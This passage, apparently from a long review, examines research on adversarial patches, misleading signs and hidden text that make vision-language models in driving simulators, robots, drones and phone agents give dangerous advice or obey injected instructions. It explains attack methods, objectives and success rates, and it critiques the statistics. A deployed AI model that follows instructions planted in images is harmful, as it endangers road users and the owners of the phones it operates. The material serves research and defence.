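| Same vision encoder, other parts different or unknown to the attacker | Zini and colleagues: 93.0–99.8% (full image) | Zini and colleagues: 1.6–47.1% (full image) | Schaeffer and colleagues: little or none (full image) |
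| Separately developed models, encoder different or undisclosed | Liu, Yang and colleagues: similarity to "Unknown" of 0.67–0.74, against 0.42–0.46 without a patch (patch) | Li and colleagues: 95% on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Claude 3.5, by a loose criterion (full image) | Schaeffer and colleagues: little or none. Bailey and colleagues: 0% (both full image) |

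## Simulated and physical tests on driving systems and robots

In Aichberger and colleagues' attacks, the altered picture stayed in one place on the screen, and the agent's software received its pixel values exactly as the attacker had saved them. A roadside poster lacks these advantages because a car's camera records it over many frames, first as a speck and then from a growing angle, in whatever light there is.

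### What a scene adds to a flat image

The size of a flat sign in a picture depends on its distance and angle. A sign of width W at distance d, turned by an angle θ away from the camera, has a width in pixels of roughly

w = f · W · cos θ / d

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. A camera with a 90-degree view and pictures 1,920 pixels wide has an f of 960. A one-metre poster is then 96 pixels wide at 10 metres and 32 at 30 metres, and turning it by 60 degrees halves those widths. If the attacker designed the pattern at 512×512 pixels, each camera pixel blends about 28 of the pattern's pixels at 10 metres and 256 at 30 metres. Fine detail disappears, so the patch has to work through coarse shapes and colours.

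An attacker covering an object that can be seen from all sides has to plan for many views. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) collected 6,000 simulated training pictures from 48 viewpoints, which combined two distances, three vertical camera angles and eight compass directions.

Printers can't reproduce all of a patch's colours, and light and shadow change the printed ones. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore penalised colours that printers reproduce badly and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Most of these studies also use expectation over transformation, the averaging over random distortions that made the 3D-printed turtle work.

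A moving car also processes more than one frame of a scene. A single wrong answer may do no harm if the next frame corrects it, so the attacker needs errors that persist. Combining frames helps the car only if the patch works in fewer than half of them. If the patch worked in 70 per cent of frames, independently in each, a majority vote over five frames would be wrong 84 per cent of the time.

### Three driving models and two posters

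*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed transfer test on driving VLMs. It compares three open models that take camera pictures and recommend an action in words. Dolphins combines a CLIP encoder with a seven-billion-parameter language model, OmniDrive uses the EVA-02 encoder, and LeapVAD uses the VLM Qwen-VL to pick out critical objects before a second part decides what to do.

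All tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene, the car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is on it, and the patch fills a one-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter. The attacker wants the model to say that the road is clear and recommend accelerating. In the other scene, the car travels at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right, and the patch fills a two-metre-wide billboard. The attacker wants the model to recommend turning right.

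The attacker can only query the models and, as in *Pandora's Box*, follows the random changes that bring the answers closer to a target sentence. Each trial adds noise ε to the current patch p, subtracts the same noise from it, and compares the scores of the two results:

slope ≈ average over ε of [ J(p + σε) − J(p − σε) ] ε / σ

Here σ sets the size of the trial changes, and J measures how far the meaning of the model's answer is from the attacker's target sentence. The researchers say each patch takes about 6,000 queries. But they averaged each trial patch over five random distortions, which would raise the total to about 30,000 if each distortion needs its own query.

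They made a patch for each model and scene and tested each patch on all three models, with five simulated approaches for each combination. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the model recommended the attacker's action, with the figure for the crossing first and the highway second.

| Patch made on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0 / 78.3 | 58.3 / 61.7 | 62.1 / 65.4 |
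| OmniDrive | 61.7 / 64.2 | 84.4 / 85.7 | 68.5 / 70.8 |
| LeapVAD | 65.2 / 68.1 | 72.1 / 74.3 | 71.7 / 73.9 |

This is a targeted change of content, and it transferred between models far more than Schaeffer and colleagues found for general-purpose models. A patch made for all three models together succeeded in 63.5 to 69.8 per cent of tests, but it was tested on those same three models, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

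### Relative and absolute transfer

Fernandez and colleagues summarise the results as transfer rates of 73 to 91 per cent. A transfer rate is not the share of frames in which the patch works. It divides success on the target by success on the source model:

transfer rate = success on target / success on source

At the crossing, the Dolphins patch succeeded in 76.0 per cent of frames on Dolphins and 58.3 per cent on OmniDrive. Its transfer rate, the second figure divided by the first, is 77 per cent. Across both scenes, transferred patches succeeded in 58.3 to 74.3 per cent of frames.

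Transfer rate and success rate on the target model can rank attacks differently. OmniDrive's patch fooled Dolphins in 61.7 per cent of frames, while Dolphins' patch fooled OmniDrive in 58.3 per cent. OmniDrive's patch still has the lower transfer rate (73 against 77 per cent), but only because it worked so well on OmniDrive itself. A patch that succeeds in just 5 per cent of frames on every model would have a transfer rate of 100 per cent.

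Two of the published rates are also wrong. At the crossing, LeapVAD's patch succeeded slightly more often on OmniDrive (72.1 per cent) than on LeapVAD (71.7), so its transfer rate is 101 per cent. The paper prints 85 per cent, which is 72.1 divided by 84.4, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The highway table has the same mistake, with 87 per cent instead of 101.

The correction makes transfer look stronger and removes the support for one of the paper's explanations. Fernandez and colleagues argue that models with CLIP-based encoders, in which they include Dolphins and LeapVAD, share weaknesses, and that OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it from patches made for the other models. In the corrected figures for the crossing, however, those patches have the highest average transfer rate on OmniDrive (89 per cent, compared with 82 for Dolphins and 81 for LeapVAD), and patches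 transfer best between OmniDrive and LeapVAD. As in the tests on general-purpose models, having similar encoders did not clearly improve transfer.

### Errors that last

A second measure in the same paper is the share of frames in which the patch pushed the model's output in the intended direction. At the crossing, this share was 78.5 to 89.1 per cent on the source models and 64.7 to 79.4 per cent after transfer, so transferred patches misled the models during most of the approach.

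It is unclear how this measure differs from the one in the table. The paper also defines the earlier figures as shares of frames, but later describes them as results for whole approaches. With five approaches, however, a success rate could only be a multiple of 20 per cent, and 58.3 is not one.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, a companion study of the same models and scenes, the same group (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how long the errors lasted. They sampled two frames per second and found that the longest unbroken run of frames in which the attack succeeded averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or three to four seconds. At 30 km/h, a car travels 25 metres or more in that time.

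They also report that the attack worked best at distances between 10 and 25 metres, where OmniDrive recommended the attacker's action in 82 to 91 per cent of frames at the crossing. They say it failed beyond 30 metres, where the patch was too small, and under 5 metres, where the view distorted it. The 30-metre limit doesn't fit the long runs on the highway. A car at 85 km/h covers the last 30 metres in 1.3 seconds, which leaves time for two or three sampled frames, but the average run there was about seven frames.

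The companion study also recorded whether the models' outputs mentioned the danger. Dolphins' output mentioned the pedestrian in 92.3 per cent of frames without a patch and 21.2 per cent with one. In the highway test, LeapVAD's output mentioned the barrier in 52.1 per cent of frames with the patch but recommended turning right in 81.7 per cent. If both figures cover the same frames, at least a third of the outputs must have mentioned the barrier and still recommended turning towards it. A patch can therefore change the decision even when the output still mentions the danger.

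Both papers describe recording the car's approach and then querying the models on the recorded frames. They call these tests closed-loop, although that term normally means that the model's decisions steer the car, and they give no collision rates. The results measure dangerous advice, which a complete vehicle with brakes, other sensors and separate safety software might not follow.

### The missing poster

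Neither study tested a plain or random poster. The comparison runs had no patch, and the companion study found dangerous advice in 3.8 to 6.3 per cent of those frames. The patched scenes added both a conspicuous coloured panel and an optimised pattern. Testing an ordinary advertisement or a panel of random noise in the same place would separate the two effects, as the toaster photograph did for Brown and colleagues.

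The researchers must have come close to running this control, because they started each patch from random noise. Their first round of queries measured how the models respond to nearly random panels, but the papers do not report those scores. An ordinary poster is unlikely to make a driving model turn into a barrier in three frames out of four. But the distraction it causes might explain some of the success at the crossing, where making the model overlook the pedestrian could be enough.

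The size of the transfer loss is also uncertain. For OmniDrive at the crossing, Fernandez and colleagues report 84.4 per cent success with a patch made for that model, while the companion study reports 71.8 per cent with the same scene and method. The companion study describes queries only to Dolphins, so its figure might come from a transferred patch, for which Fernandez and colleagues report 58.3 per cent. Either way, two nearly identical experiments differ by about 13 points, which is as much as patches lost on average when transferred to another model.

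### One patch for several robots

Vision-language-action models output robot movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used gradients from one such model, OpenVLA, to make a universal patch for models of this kind. The patch measures 50×50 pixels in a 224×224 picture, or 5 per cent of its area, and in the tests it did not cover any object the robot needed.

The objective does not ask for a particular movement. It tries to change the model's visual tokens as much as possible:

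maximise over p: average over x, T of [ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₁ + aC + bA + cS ]

Here f produces the visual tokens, x is the clean picture and x′ is the picture with the patch at a random position and angle T. The first term is the total size of the change, and C rewards changes that point away from the clean tokens. A rewards extra attention to the patch from the instruction's words. S pulls the patch's tokens towards common command words such as "open" or "left" and away from the actual instruction. The constants a, b and c set the balance between the terms.

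The method also adds faint noise to each training picture to counteract the patch. Training the patch to work despite this noise is meant to stop it from relying on quirks of the surrogate model.

Lu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. Suppose the target's visual tokens are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, with a matrix M that converts one into the other. Then

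‖change on target‖ ≥ s · ‖change on surrogate‖ − e

where s is the smallest factor by which M can shrink a change and e limits the part that M doesn't explain. A large enough change on the surrogate therefore guarantees some change on the target. The guarantee is empty if s is near zero or e is large, and the best linear fit explained only about 65 per cent of the variation in the target's tokens. The inequality also promises only that the tokens will move, in no particular direction, which may be enough to make a robot fail but not to make it do something chosen.

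The researchers tested the patch in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten household tasks, and ran each task ten times. The table gives the percentage of tasks the robot completed, so a low figure means the attack succeeded.

| Model under attack | Relation to the surrogate | No patch | Patch made on simulated pictures | Patch made on real-robot pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Same model | 76.5 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
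| OpenVLA-oft-w | Retrained by an improved method on all four groups | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-oft | Retrained separately for each group | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | Developed separately | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

In the last column, which the paper calls the physical setting, only the training pictures came from a real robot. The tests that gave the 40.25 per cent figure ran in the same simulator as the others. Lu and colleagues suggest that real robots are harder to attack partly because their mechanics smooth out errors, but that cannot explain a result from a simulated arm.

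The fall from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent is large, but OpenVLA-oft-w is OpenVLA with further training. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that pictures transferred between versions of one model and not to others. Similar training seems to matter here as well. The surrogate for the simulated setting had been trained on LIBERO's longest tasks, and the patch cut the success rate of the OpenVLA-oft version trained on those same tasks to 3 per cent. Four of six patches made with older objectives cut it to 3 or 4 per cent. On the other three groups of tasks, success rates with the new patch were 43 to 66 per cent.

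π0 has a different architecture, different training data and a different way of producing movements, and the patch reduced its success by only 6 to 8.5 points. For comparison, a patch of random noise reduced OpenVLA's own success by 4.8 points, from 76.5 to 71.7 per cent. The loss on π0 is probably real, since each percentage comes from 400 attempts, but without a random patch tested on π0 itself, much of it could come from having a strange square in view.

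The researchers also removed parts of the objective and tested the new patches on OpenVLA-oft. Task success rose only from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent without the attention term, which is well within chance variation, but it rose to 85.75 per cent without the two terms that change the visual tokens. Fu and colleagues' attack on image classifiers had also gained little from its attention term.

Some of the patches made with older objectives look like the robot's gripper. These patches transferred less well than the new patch, and Lu and colleagues interpret the resemblance as a sign that they depend too closely on the robot and scenes used to make them. Recognisable content seemed to help M-Attack's pictures transfer to commercial models, but a picture of one particular gripper may be too specific to work elsewhere.

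### A stop sign on a parked car

Guo and colleagues attacked general-purpose VLMs that receive a driving scene and questions about it. They wanted the models to report a stop sign that wasn't there, because an unexpected stop can cause a collision.

The method first finds a plausible place for the patch. A segmentation program divides the photograph into numbered regions, and GPT-4o picks the one best suited to a painted advertisement, preferably a large, flat, unobstructed surface such as the side of a building or a parked vehicle. The method then draws a mask around the centre of that region and shrinks it during the optimisation, keeping the parts where, judging by the gradient, a change would help most. The final patch covers at most the area of a 120×120-pixel square, about 1 per cent of a 1600×900 photograph.

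The pattern comes from an extended version of M-Attack, with a generated picture of a stop sign as the target. CLIP encoders compare the altered photograph with the target, using both the whole pictures and compressed summaries of their separate visual tokens. Every random section cut from the altered photograph must include the centre of the patch, because the optimiser cannot use a section without the patch. No colour value may change by more than 16/255, so the patch only faintly alters the existing surface.

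The researchers tested twelve models on 992 photographs from nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes. Three of the models were open, five were commercial and four reason before answering. In one question, the model had to name the object most likely to influence the car's next decision. In another, it had to choose between braking, accelerating, turning left, turning right and going straight. The researchers used GPT-4o to judge how closely each answer matched the intended result. The table gives the success rates in per cent for eight of the models.

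| Model | Reports a stop sign | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (90 billion) | 37.2 | 33.4 |
| QVQ-Plus | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 15.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.5 | 11.8 or 14.1 |

The paper lists Claude Sonnet 4 twice for the second question, with different results. On the remaining four models, the chosen action matched in 10.3 to 21.5 per cent of cases. None of the models in the table reported a stop sign in unaltered photographs, so ordinary mistakes don't explain the success on the first question.

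The figures in the second column may largely repeat those in the first instead of measuring changed decisions. An answer counts if the judge rates it at 0.7 or more, and the judge's instructions allow that rating for text that mentions a stop sign in traffic, even if the car doesn't stop.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues also confined the original M-Attack to a 120×120 square, and it succeeded in 29.4 per cent of cases on GPT-4o. When M-Attack could change the whole picture, it had succeeded in 61.4 per cent of cases on the same model at the same similarity threshold. The photographs, targets and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that an attacker who can change only 1 per cent of a picture may succeed about half as often as one who can change all of it. The result is also some of the best evidence that a small sub-image can transfer to commercial models, though the models tested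 are all now more than a year old.

This success depends on having the photograph in advance, because the method uses it to choose where to place the patch and to blend it in. The method also computes a new pattern for each photograph, which takes about two and a half minutes, so the patch is not universal. In traffic, the view would change as the car moved.

### Printed patches before real cameras

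Guo and colleagues also printed patches, put them up in ten residential and road scenes, and photographed the scenes with a phone. The test did not use a moving car. The table shows in how many of the ten scenes each model reported the chosen object.

| Model | Patch inserted digitally | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 |

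Across the four models, the digital patches succeeded 15 times out of 40 and the printed ones 8 times. Printing and photographing the patches roughly halved their success rate, even though the researchers had prepared for changes in position, size, angle and light. Ten scenes give only a rough estimate, since two successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 56 per cent.

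*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests on small real vehicles. The vision-language model Dolphins gave commands such as to keep going straight, and a LLaMA language model converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. The researchers stuck printed patches on a model stop sign and on another small vehicle. One car then drove past the sign, and another crashed into the patched vehicle. The cars completed only 72.22 per cent of their runs without an attack, so these two failures are weak evidence that the patches worked unless a larger number of patched and unpatched runs confirms the difference.

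Lu and colleagues also tested their patch on a real robot arm. They tried three tasks, three times, with the patch in view in different positions, and the robot failed every time. A robot that normally works would be unlikely to fail this consistently, but the paper gives only examples of successful runs without the patch, not a success rate, and reports no real-world test with a random patch. The results therefore don't show how much of the failure came from the optimised pattern.

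The driving group has no physical results. In the companion study, Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that attacks found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems, but they leave tests with real displays to future work. The losses in Guo and colleagues' printed tests are a reason to doubt that success rates would be as high with real displays as in simulation.

### Why transfer looks easier here

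These studies found transfer, whereas Bailey, Schaeffer and their colleagues found little or none. Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as success. A driving model chooses between a few actions, so a patch only has to change which one it chooses. At the crossing, a model that fails to detect the pedestrian will probably recommend driving on, so a patch that hides part of the scene can achieve the attacker's goal. The highway is a stricter test, because a model that misreads the scene would not be expected to recommend turning right. Transfer was slightly stronger there, so the loose goal at the crossing can't fully explain the difference.

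As small errors accumulate, an attacker becomes less likely to get an exact string from a model but more likely to disrupt a robot's task, where any failure counts as success for the attacker. If a patch ruined 1 per cent of movements and the robot could never recover, the robot would complete only about 13 per cent of tasks that take 200 movements. Real robots can often correct a bad movement, but a modest disturbance can still cause many failures.

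How closely the models are related explains much of the robot result, as the small effect on π0 shows. It is a less convincing explanation for the three driving models, which have different encoders and language models but may be alike in another way. Guo and colleagues excluded specialised models such as Dolphins from their tests because they consider them too closely fitted to particular datasets and scenes. If they are right, such models may be easy to push into a stock answer, and results from them would be weak evidence about general-purpose VLMs.

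Larger patches caused more failures in Lu and colleagues' robot tests, where OpenVLA-oft completed 79.75 per cent of tasks with a patch covering 3 per cent of the picture, 61.5 per cent with 5 per cent, and 20.75 per cent with 10 per cent. Size can't explain the results in CARLA, where the poster takes up 5 to 7 per cent of the picture's width, and less than 1 per cent of its area, ten metres before the crossing. Dolphins receives pictures of 336×336 pixels, so if the frame keeps its proportions, the poster is only 17 to 24 pixels wide at that distance and touches 4 to 9 of the encoder's 576 squares. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a patch covering 3.2 per cent of the picture never produced the chosen sentence, even with full access to the model. A much smaller poster, made without access to the weights, changed the recommended action on other models in most frames. This may be because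 changing an action is a looser goal than producing a chosen sentence, but the looser goal also makes the lack of a comparison with a plain or random poster a serious gap.

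## Sub-images that carry readable text

The posters in the CARLA tests bore patterns that meant nothing to people. An attacker could fill them with words instead, which takes no gradients and relies on a skill that VLMs share. But reading is only half of the attack, because the words must also change the model's answer:

P(success) = P(model reads the text) × P(text changes the answer, once read)

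Experiments with readable sub-images differ in which of these factors they measure, and readers can easily mistake a high value of the first factor for a high value of their product.

### Choosing the words, then the colours

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead drones and cars that take decisions from a VLM. Their attacker can put up a sign and query the model, but has no access to its weights and can't touch the vehicle. They also assume that the attacker knows the task and the standing instructions that the system gives the model. They add the sign to the picture with the same mask formula as a patch. The attacker looks for the wording w and the colours c of the letters and background that together produce the chosen answer in as many training pictures as possible:

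maximise over w, c: Σᵢ 1[ f(x′ᵢ, q) = yᵢ ]

where x′ᵢ is picture i with the sign in it, f is the VLM, q its prompt and yᵢ the answer the attacker wants. The term 1[…] is 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't.

This count has no gradient to follow, and the number of possible phrases is enormous, so the researchers split the search into two stages. In the first, a language model receives a description of the task and proposes short phrases. Each phrase is placed on a plain, high-contrast sign, and the language model receives the target's response before it proposes the next one. This produces a list of ten phrases. The second stage draws random combinations of a phrase and colours, keeps those that succeeded most often, and draws new combinations more like them.

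### Drones, driving and a small robot

Burbano and colleagues tried the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5, an open model with eight billion parameters. In one task, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, where the attacker had put the sign. In another, the driving system DriveLM queried the VLM about pictures from six cameras and then chose the car's next action. The third used CloudTrack, a program that helps drones find objects, to search for a police car. The attacker had labelled a civilian car as one.

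On the pictures used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the crowded roof in 72.8 per cent of cases and the attacker's driving action in 81.8 per cent. (The 72.8 per cent figure comes from the paper's table of results, but the paper's introduction and The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* give 68.1 per cent.) The table below shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer on new pictures, in per cent.

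| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Finding a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| DriveLM | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

The last two rows come from a small laboratory robot. The researchers parked a second robot in its way, printed the signs, and took photographs with the first robot's camera in different positions and light. The percentages show how often the model responded to these photographs with a command to go ahead. In a separate flight simulation, the model's output did determine where the drone went, and the drone landed on a debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of flights with the sign and in none without it.

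The attack results on InternVL are less impressive than they look, because the model often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign in the image. On DriveLM, adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 points, and the published margins of error, about 15 points on each rate, overlap.

Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean success on new pictures with the same model, which is universality across host images. They searched for signs separately for each model, so their figures don't show whether a sign made for GPT-4o would work on InternVL. Signs worked better on new pictures when they were designed for several pictures at once. Those made for a single landing scene succeeded in 84.4 per cent of cases on that scene and 48.4 per cent on new ones, whereas the universal sign's success rate barely fell. Aichberger and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern with screenshots.

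### Wording matters more than appearance

Burbano and colleagues also tested the effects of wording and colour separately on the landing and police-car tasks. They took a phrase from SceneTAP, an earlier method that writes a text for each picture in one attempt, and optimised only its colours. GPT-4o then chose the wrong roof in 6.3 per cent of cases and never picked the wrong car. When they used phrases from their own list in plain colours, the rates were 25.5 per cent for the roof and 86.5 per cent for the car. When they optimised both wording and colours, the rates were 72.8 and 92.0 per cent.

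The first pair of figures also provides the control that the CARLA posters lacked. A sign with badly chosen words had almost no effect on GPT-4o, so the presence of a conspicuous object can't by itself explain why the other signs worked. The control doesn't rule this out as clearly for InternVL, which picked the wrong car in 40.5 per cent of cases with the badly worded signs and 14.5 per cent without a sign.

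The effect of colour is harder to interpret. If the results for plain colours are averages over all the listed phrases, some of the jump from 25.5 to 72.8 per cent comes from picking the best phrase. But in one of the paper's examples, DriveLM did not follow a sign at first, then did when only the colours changed. The new colours did not alter the sign's meaning to a human reader, so the effect of a readable sign may depend partly on the quirks of one model, as it does with an optimised pattern.

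An attack can succeed even when the model's output mentions the danger. GPT-4o's answers about the robot mentioned the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but cited the sign as the reason to proceed. LeapVAD's output also often mentioned the concrete barrier but still recommended turning right.

### Hiding the text in a photograph

A driver or passer-by can read these signs, so other researchers have tried to make the text faint. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and sent the results to GPT-4-turbo. They counted an attack as successful if the model produced the attacker's short text instead of describing the photograph.

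Twelve phrasings of the instruction, written in bright, easily visible letters, each succeeded in 73 to 100 per cent of cases. When the letters were made smaller, the average success rate of the eight phrasings that had scored at least 90 per cent fell to 38 per cent at the largest reduced size and to zero at the smallest.

Nagaraja and colleagues hid the text using a segmentation program that divided the photograph into regions and gave priority to large, uniform ones such as pavement or water. They then compared three ways of matching the letters to the background. Blending each pixel of a letter with the pixel beneath it succeeded in at most 10 per cent of cases, and matching each letter to its immediate surroundings in at most 25 per cent. Using a single colour for the whole text, close to the region's average, succeeded in 41 per cent, and in 64 per cent when they also tailored the wording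 to the objects in the photograph. Letters in a single colour probably keep clearer outlines, which would help a model read them and might also help people. The researchers report no test with human viewers, so the 64 per cent is the success rate for text that they themselves judged to be well hidden.

The set-up also favoured the attacker because the model received the photograph without any question from a user, so the embedded text only had to override the model's default behaviour of describing pictures. The researchers expect the method to work on other models, but they tested it only on GPT-4-turbo, which is now old.

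### Faint words against faint noise

In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) compared hidden text with gradient-based attacks on LLaVA-Next-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. The model had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options, and it was right 91.0 per cent of the time on 500 unaltered photographs. The attacker tried to make it choose one particular wrong breed. Without an attack, it would choose that breed about 3 per cent of the time if its mistakes were spread evenly across the three wrong options.

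Zhu's program finds areas of even colour and shifts the pixels inside the letters by at most ε. The gradient attacks could change every pixel by up to ε. One attack computed its noise on a LLaVA model with seven billion parameters, and the other used only the vision encoder, which the two models share. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, then the percentage of answers in which the model chose the attacker's breed. For the gradient attacks, it gives the best result on each measure.

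| Limit ε | Text: wrong / chosen breed | Gradient attacks: wrong / chosen breed |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.2 / 37.6 | 23.6 / 7.8 |
| 16/255 | 66.6 / 65.4 | 32.6 / 11.8 |
| 32/255 | 77.0 / 76.6 | 46.2 / 12.6 |

Nearly all the errors caused by text were the ones the attacker wanted, while the noise mostly disrupted the model's output without producing the intended error. The noise performed this poorly even though its best results came from a version that let the attacker alter the picture after the model had resized it, which an outsider couldn't do.

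Zhu lacked the computing power for a white-box attack on the 72-billion-parameter model, however, so the comparison is only with noise transferred from a smaller model. The attack through the smaller model ran for only 50 steps, whereas Aichberger and colleagues allowed up to 600 for their easiest case. Neither attack used the random cropping that made M-Attack successful on GPT-4o. Zhu's results show that text can attack a large model effectively with little computation, but a better transfer method might narrow the gap between text and noise.

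Burbano and colleagues also compared their signs with an optimised pattern, which had the advantage of full access to the model. On LLaVA-1.6, a universal patch covering 5.5 per cent of the picture caused the wrong landing choice in 10 per cent of cases, and one covering 64 per cent did so in 40 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning protected it, because the optimisation targeted only the final answer. But the figures for their signs come from other models. The patch may also have been weak, since Bailey and colleagues had controlled an entire sentence with a patch covering 7.2 per cent, though on a single host image. A further test by Burbano and colleagues is more telling. They used gradients to adjust the colours and position of the text on InternVL, and this worked about as well as searching by queries.

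The programs used by Zhu and by Nagaraja and colleagues could both search the whole photograph for a good place to put the text, and Zhu's could repeat the text up to eight times. Someone who controls only one poster would have less choice.

### Reading is not obeying

Before the main experiment, Zhu put visible text on a photograph of a tiger and showed it to about ten VLMs. All of them could report the text when asked. Only LLaVA-Next-72B, Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed a simple instruction in the picture, and only the two GPT models followed a harder one to describe a different animal. The smaller models therefore had a high probability of reading the text but a probability close to zero of following it. Zhu attributes the difference to size, since larger models are generally better at following instructions.

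One photograph can't establish a rule, and InternVL2.5, with eight billion parameters, is an exception. Burbano and colleagues' signs may have been easier for it to follow than Zhu's text, which instructed the models to abandon their task. The label on the civilian car answered the question the model had been given, so the model could continue its task and still be wrong.

The distinction matters most for a widely reported result on Android phones. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run on a PC and operate a phone through screenshots. A malicious app on the phone lays almost transparent text over the screen, and the agent's next screenshot includes it. At 2 per cent opacity, the text changes a colour value by at most about 5 steps out of 255, less than the strictest limit in Zhu's experiment. The researchers cite about 5 per cent opacity as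 the level below which people stop noticing such text.

All six models in the test could read the text in the sub-image. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4V extracted it in 20 of 20 trials, Qwen3-VL-Plus in 19 and AutoGLM-Phone in 18. With 20 trials, a score of 18 is compatible with a true rate between about 68 and 99 per cent. The text was a neutral sentence that contained no request, and a trial succeeded if the model extracted it, so the experiment measured only whether the models could read the text.

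Another test placed a short command in the corners of a phone screenshot. The phone's display has rounded corners, but the screenshot is a full rectangle, so it contains pixels that the user never sees, in a strip about 78 pixels wide on one phone. All five agents recognised the command, though the test again measured only recognition, not whether the agents followed it.

Zhang and colleagues show one agent, AppAgent, obeying injected text. Invisible text disguised as a system message made the agent pause, which gave the malicious app time to alter the next screenshot. The agent then followed an instruction in the altered screenshot to type some text, and a flaw in its software ran part of that text as a harmless command on the PC. In a separate test of the same flaw, injected text started a program on the PC in 20 of 20 trials with four of the five agents. These results show that agents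 can act on such text, but the success rate of an attack that relies on a software flaw is a poor guide to how often a model would abandon a user's request to follow an instruction it had merely read.

### Newer agents and use outside research

Two other studies from 2026 come closer to measuring obedience in realistic conditions. *MIRAGE* generated screens for ten mobile apps in which the attacker controls only content that an ordinary user could post. All five agents it tested were vulnerable. The study had no matching runs with harmless content, so some of the wrong actions may have been ordinary mistakes. It also didn't follow the agents beyond the first wrong step.

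*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that instructions in pictures controlled the exact output of commercial models available only as a service. The pictures accompanied a realistic, harmless request, and the attack had some success even before its wording and design were adapted to the model's responses. If independent tests confirm this control, readable text can achieve on such models what optimised patterns have achieved almost exclusively with white-box access. The study also found that an instruction in a picture can make an instruction in ordinary text succeed where it had failed alone.

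General figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips text into a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction, can't replace the data missing from these results. The Decoder cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 followed injected instructions at least once in more than 30 per cent of cases when the attacker had ten attempts, or about 3.5 per cent per attempt if the attempts were independent. The article doesn't separate instructions in pictures from instructions in text, so the figure is weak evidence about posters or posted images.

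Zidong Zhang, the first author of the Android study, told The Hacker News in July 2026 that his team had no evidence of anyone using its techniques outside a controlled setting. His statement covers only those techniques, which require a malicious app on the phone, an agent in the middle of a task and a debugging connection that most users never switch on. The researchers suggest that hidden text in a picture sent through a messaging app could remove the need for the malicious app, but they didn't measure this.

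### Words compared with optimised patterns

A plain sign reveals its purpose to passers-by, who may find a coloured square odd without guessing what it is for. Attackers can make a sign's purpose less obvious by using a language that few people nearby can read. Burbano and colleagues show examples of DriveLM following signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, but they give no success rates. Attackers can also use faint text, though it is considerably less reliable on photographs.

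The two approaches also require different knowledge. Liu and colleagues conclude from their tests on computer agents that an optimised patch is dangerous when the attacker has trained it against both the target model and the rules the agent's software uses to interpret the model's output. Text needs no such training, but knowing the task helps. CHAI's attacker knew the system's standing instructions, and Burbano and colleagues had to query the model to find which phrases worked.

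Text also appears to transfer more broadly, although the evidence is stronger that models read it than that they obey it. Six models from several companies could read the same faint sentence without any adjustment, far more than optimised patterns have achieved. Patterns made to control a model's responses mostly transferred to close relatives of the surrogate, whereas the text in Zhu's tiger picture changed the answers of only the most capable models, whoever had made them. That may change if developers teach newer models to distrust instructions in pictures.

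Words are easier for software to find than a pattern of unknown shape, but harder to discard, because an agent that ignores all text in a picture can't read a stop sign or a web page. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car can't easily tell which signs are legitimate, since some signs move and a road worker may hold up one that is on no map. In *MIRAGE*, how realistic the injected content looked did not predict whether it worked, so filtering out screens that look wrong wouldn't reliably stop it either.

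### Whether this is still an adversarial image

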